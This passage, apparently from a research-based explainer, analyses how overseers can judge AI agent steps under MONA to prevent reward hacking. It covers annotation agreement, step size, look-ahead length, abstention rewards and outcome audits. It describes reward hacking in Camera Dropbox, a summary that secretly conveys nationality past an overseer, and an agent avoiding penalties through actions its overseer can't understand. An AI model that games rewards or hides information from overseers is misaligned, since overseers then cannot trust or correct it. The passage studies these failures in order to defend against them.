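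Agreement can be much lower when the categories are vague. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a person and a language model labelled 56 steps by type of behaviour, and their kappa was only 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The sample is tiny, and the labels described what the agent was doing without rating how well it did it.

Cost is another obstacle. *Failure as a Process* covers 1,794 runs with more than 63,000 steps, and calls purely manual labelling of them prohibitively expensive. At two minutes a step, one person would need about 2,100 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. Training an agent can require far more runs.

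High agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, because annotators can share a mistake. To test foresight, researchers could show people a run up to a certain step and ask which of two actions is better. They could then continue the run many times from each action and check whether the action people chose succeeds more often. This is possible whenever a simulated task can restart from the same point. With 50 continuations from each action, the difference in success rates has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points, so detecting small differences would take many more continuations.

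The labels do support judging steps separately from results. In Fan and colleagues' data, annotators marked between 4% and 14% of the steps in successful runs as harmful, depending on the type of task, and between 26% and 64% of the steps in failed runs as helpful. Rewarding every step according to the final result would encourage those harmful steps and discourage those helpful ones.

### Hours or steps

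Agents now work on some tasks for hours, so developers need to choose whether to measure the overseer's horizon in clock time or in steps. One agent may wait three hours for a calculation to finish and then read the answer. Another may run a hundred commands in five minutes, choosing each according to the result of the last. The second is much harder to predict, although its horizon is shorter in clock time.

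The number of dependent steps is usually the better measure inside a simulated task, where little changes unless the agent acts. Independent steps shouldn't count, because if an agent renames 200 unrelated files, one mistake doesn't affect the other 199. But when each step builds on the one before, as in the chain model described earlier, even rare misjudgements add up over 200 steps.

Clock time matters more once the agent works in a real company, because other people and programs keep changing the system. Deleting the column takes a single command, but the billing run it affects happens three weeks later. In the meantime, someone might repair the forgotten script or write another one that needs the column.

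It is also unclear what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues end a step whenever the agent receives a reward or a response it could react to, but a single command can start a script that makes a thousand changes. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Annotrace*, note that annotation tools don't make clear which unit of an agent's work people should label. Until there is a common definition, the most informative approach is to record both the time and the number of dependent steps before the outcome, and test which better predicts the overseer's errors.

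### Choosing the step size and the look-ahead

Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for future agents whose reward hacking people can't reliably detect. They don't recommend it for today's systems, for which they advise more monitoring first. They recommend that the overseer judge the largest step she can evaluate accurately, provided that the agent couldn't do unacceptable harm within it.

Splitting a task into smaller steps makes each step easier to inspect, but it doesn't make the consequences appear sooner. If one command deletes a database column, a reviewer who approves each command separately still has to predict the effects three weeks later.

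Smaller steps can also be harder to rank. Suppose a plan is better than its alternative by 1, and the noise in the overseer's judgements is also 1. She ranks the two plans correctly 76% of the time. If she instead judges them in four equal parts, each better by 0.25, with the same noise for each part, she ranks each pair correctly only 57% of the time. Her noise would have to fall to 0.25 to keep her accuracy at 76%. She also has to make four times as many judgements, and may overlook what the parts do together.

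Developers also choose how many steps ahead training lets the agent look. In a variant of MONA, training counts the rewards from the next few steps and adds the overseer's approval of the position the agent reaches. In Camera Dropbox, looking further ahead generally improved performance but also made reward hacking more common. The agent could safely look further ahead when blocking the camera took more boxes. But in a real task, developers don't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they have to guess cautiously and give up some performance.

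A short look-ahead doesn't rule out reward hacking either, because an agent can do the first part of a hack by accident. It may then be close enough to the reward to learn the rest.

Developers can also shorten the period that the overseer has to predict. Asking her what an action will achieve by tomorrow should reduce her errors, but the reward then leaves out any harm that comes later, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid breaking the billing run.

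### Comparing, abstaining and taking more care

Comparing actions removes any error that affects them all equally, but not an error that affects only one, such as overrating the action with the more confident explanation. It also requires the agent to propose at least two actions and the overseer to study each one. A comparison doesn't show whether the better action is good enough, so she may reward the less harmful of two bad changes.

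The overseer could also decline to judge close cases. Suppose the noise level and the true difference are both 1, and she abstains whenever her ratings differ by less than 1. She then judges 58% of the pairs and is right on 86% of those, compared with 76% when she judges every pair. The agent learns nothing from the other 42%, which may include the decisions where it most needs guidance.

The reward given when the overseer abstains also matters. If a bad step earns −1 and an abstention earns 0, the agent can avoid penalties by acting in ways the overseer doesn't understand. If an abstention also earns −1, the agent will avoid unfamiliar actions, including good ones. Leaving steps with abstentions out of training avoids both incentives but leaves the agent's existing habits in place.

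Spending more effort on each judgement can reduce noise and uncover hidden facts, such as the forgotten script. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers could even commission research projects or set up prediction markets, since training can use judgements collected in advance. But if a thorough investigation takes an hour and a quick rating takes two minutes, overseers can investigate only one thirtieth as many steps as they could rate in the same time.

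Better predictors can also reintroduce the problem that MONA is meant to solve. In the loan environment, traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary secretly conveys nationality. They would correctly predict a high reward, and an overseer who relied on the market would approve the summary without knowing why it scored well. The overseer needs predictors who forecast what she cares about, which is harder than forecasting the measured reward.

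### Checking outcomes without training on them

An overseer who never sees outcomes can't tell whether she is biased. Developers could follow up on a random sample of approved steps and compare the results with her predictions, while keeping those results out of the agent's reward. This comparison should eventually reveal a consistent bias.

Rare disasters are difficult to find by sampling approved changes. If 1% of approved changes destroy data, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The sample also leaves out rejected actions, unless developers try some of them in a simulation.

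The separation between checking and training is also hard to maintain. If developers change the overseer's instructions after each check and keep whichever version leads to the best measured outcomes, then over many rounds the overseer will come to approve whatever raises that measure, including hacks that nobody has noticed. Making only occasional corrections, for errors that people understand, carries less of this risk but fixes the overseer's mistakes more slowly.

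### Good moves the overseer cannot recognise

MONA prevents an agent from learning plans that the overseer doesn't understand, whether they are harmful or good. Farquhar and colleagues think AlphaGo's move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn under MONA, because the move's value surprised human experts.

How much this reduces the agent's performance depends on what the overseer has to predict. The safest option is to approve an action only if it would help her complete the task herself, which limits the agent to plans that she could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues think it will often be better for her to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next. She can then approve a database design that she could not have invented, as long as she can see why it would work.

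Some good actions will still look pointless to the person rating the agent's steps. If the agent proposes an unfamiliar way of storing data that would halve the company's costs, and she sees only extra complexity, training will discourage such proposals. The loss is small if ordinary methods work nearly as well, but large if the company wanted the agent mainly to find solutions its engineers had missed.
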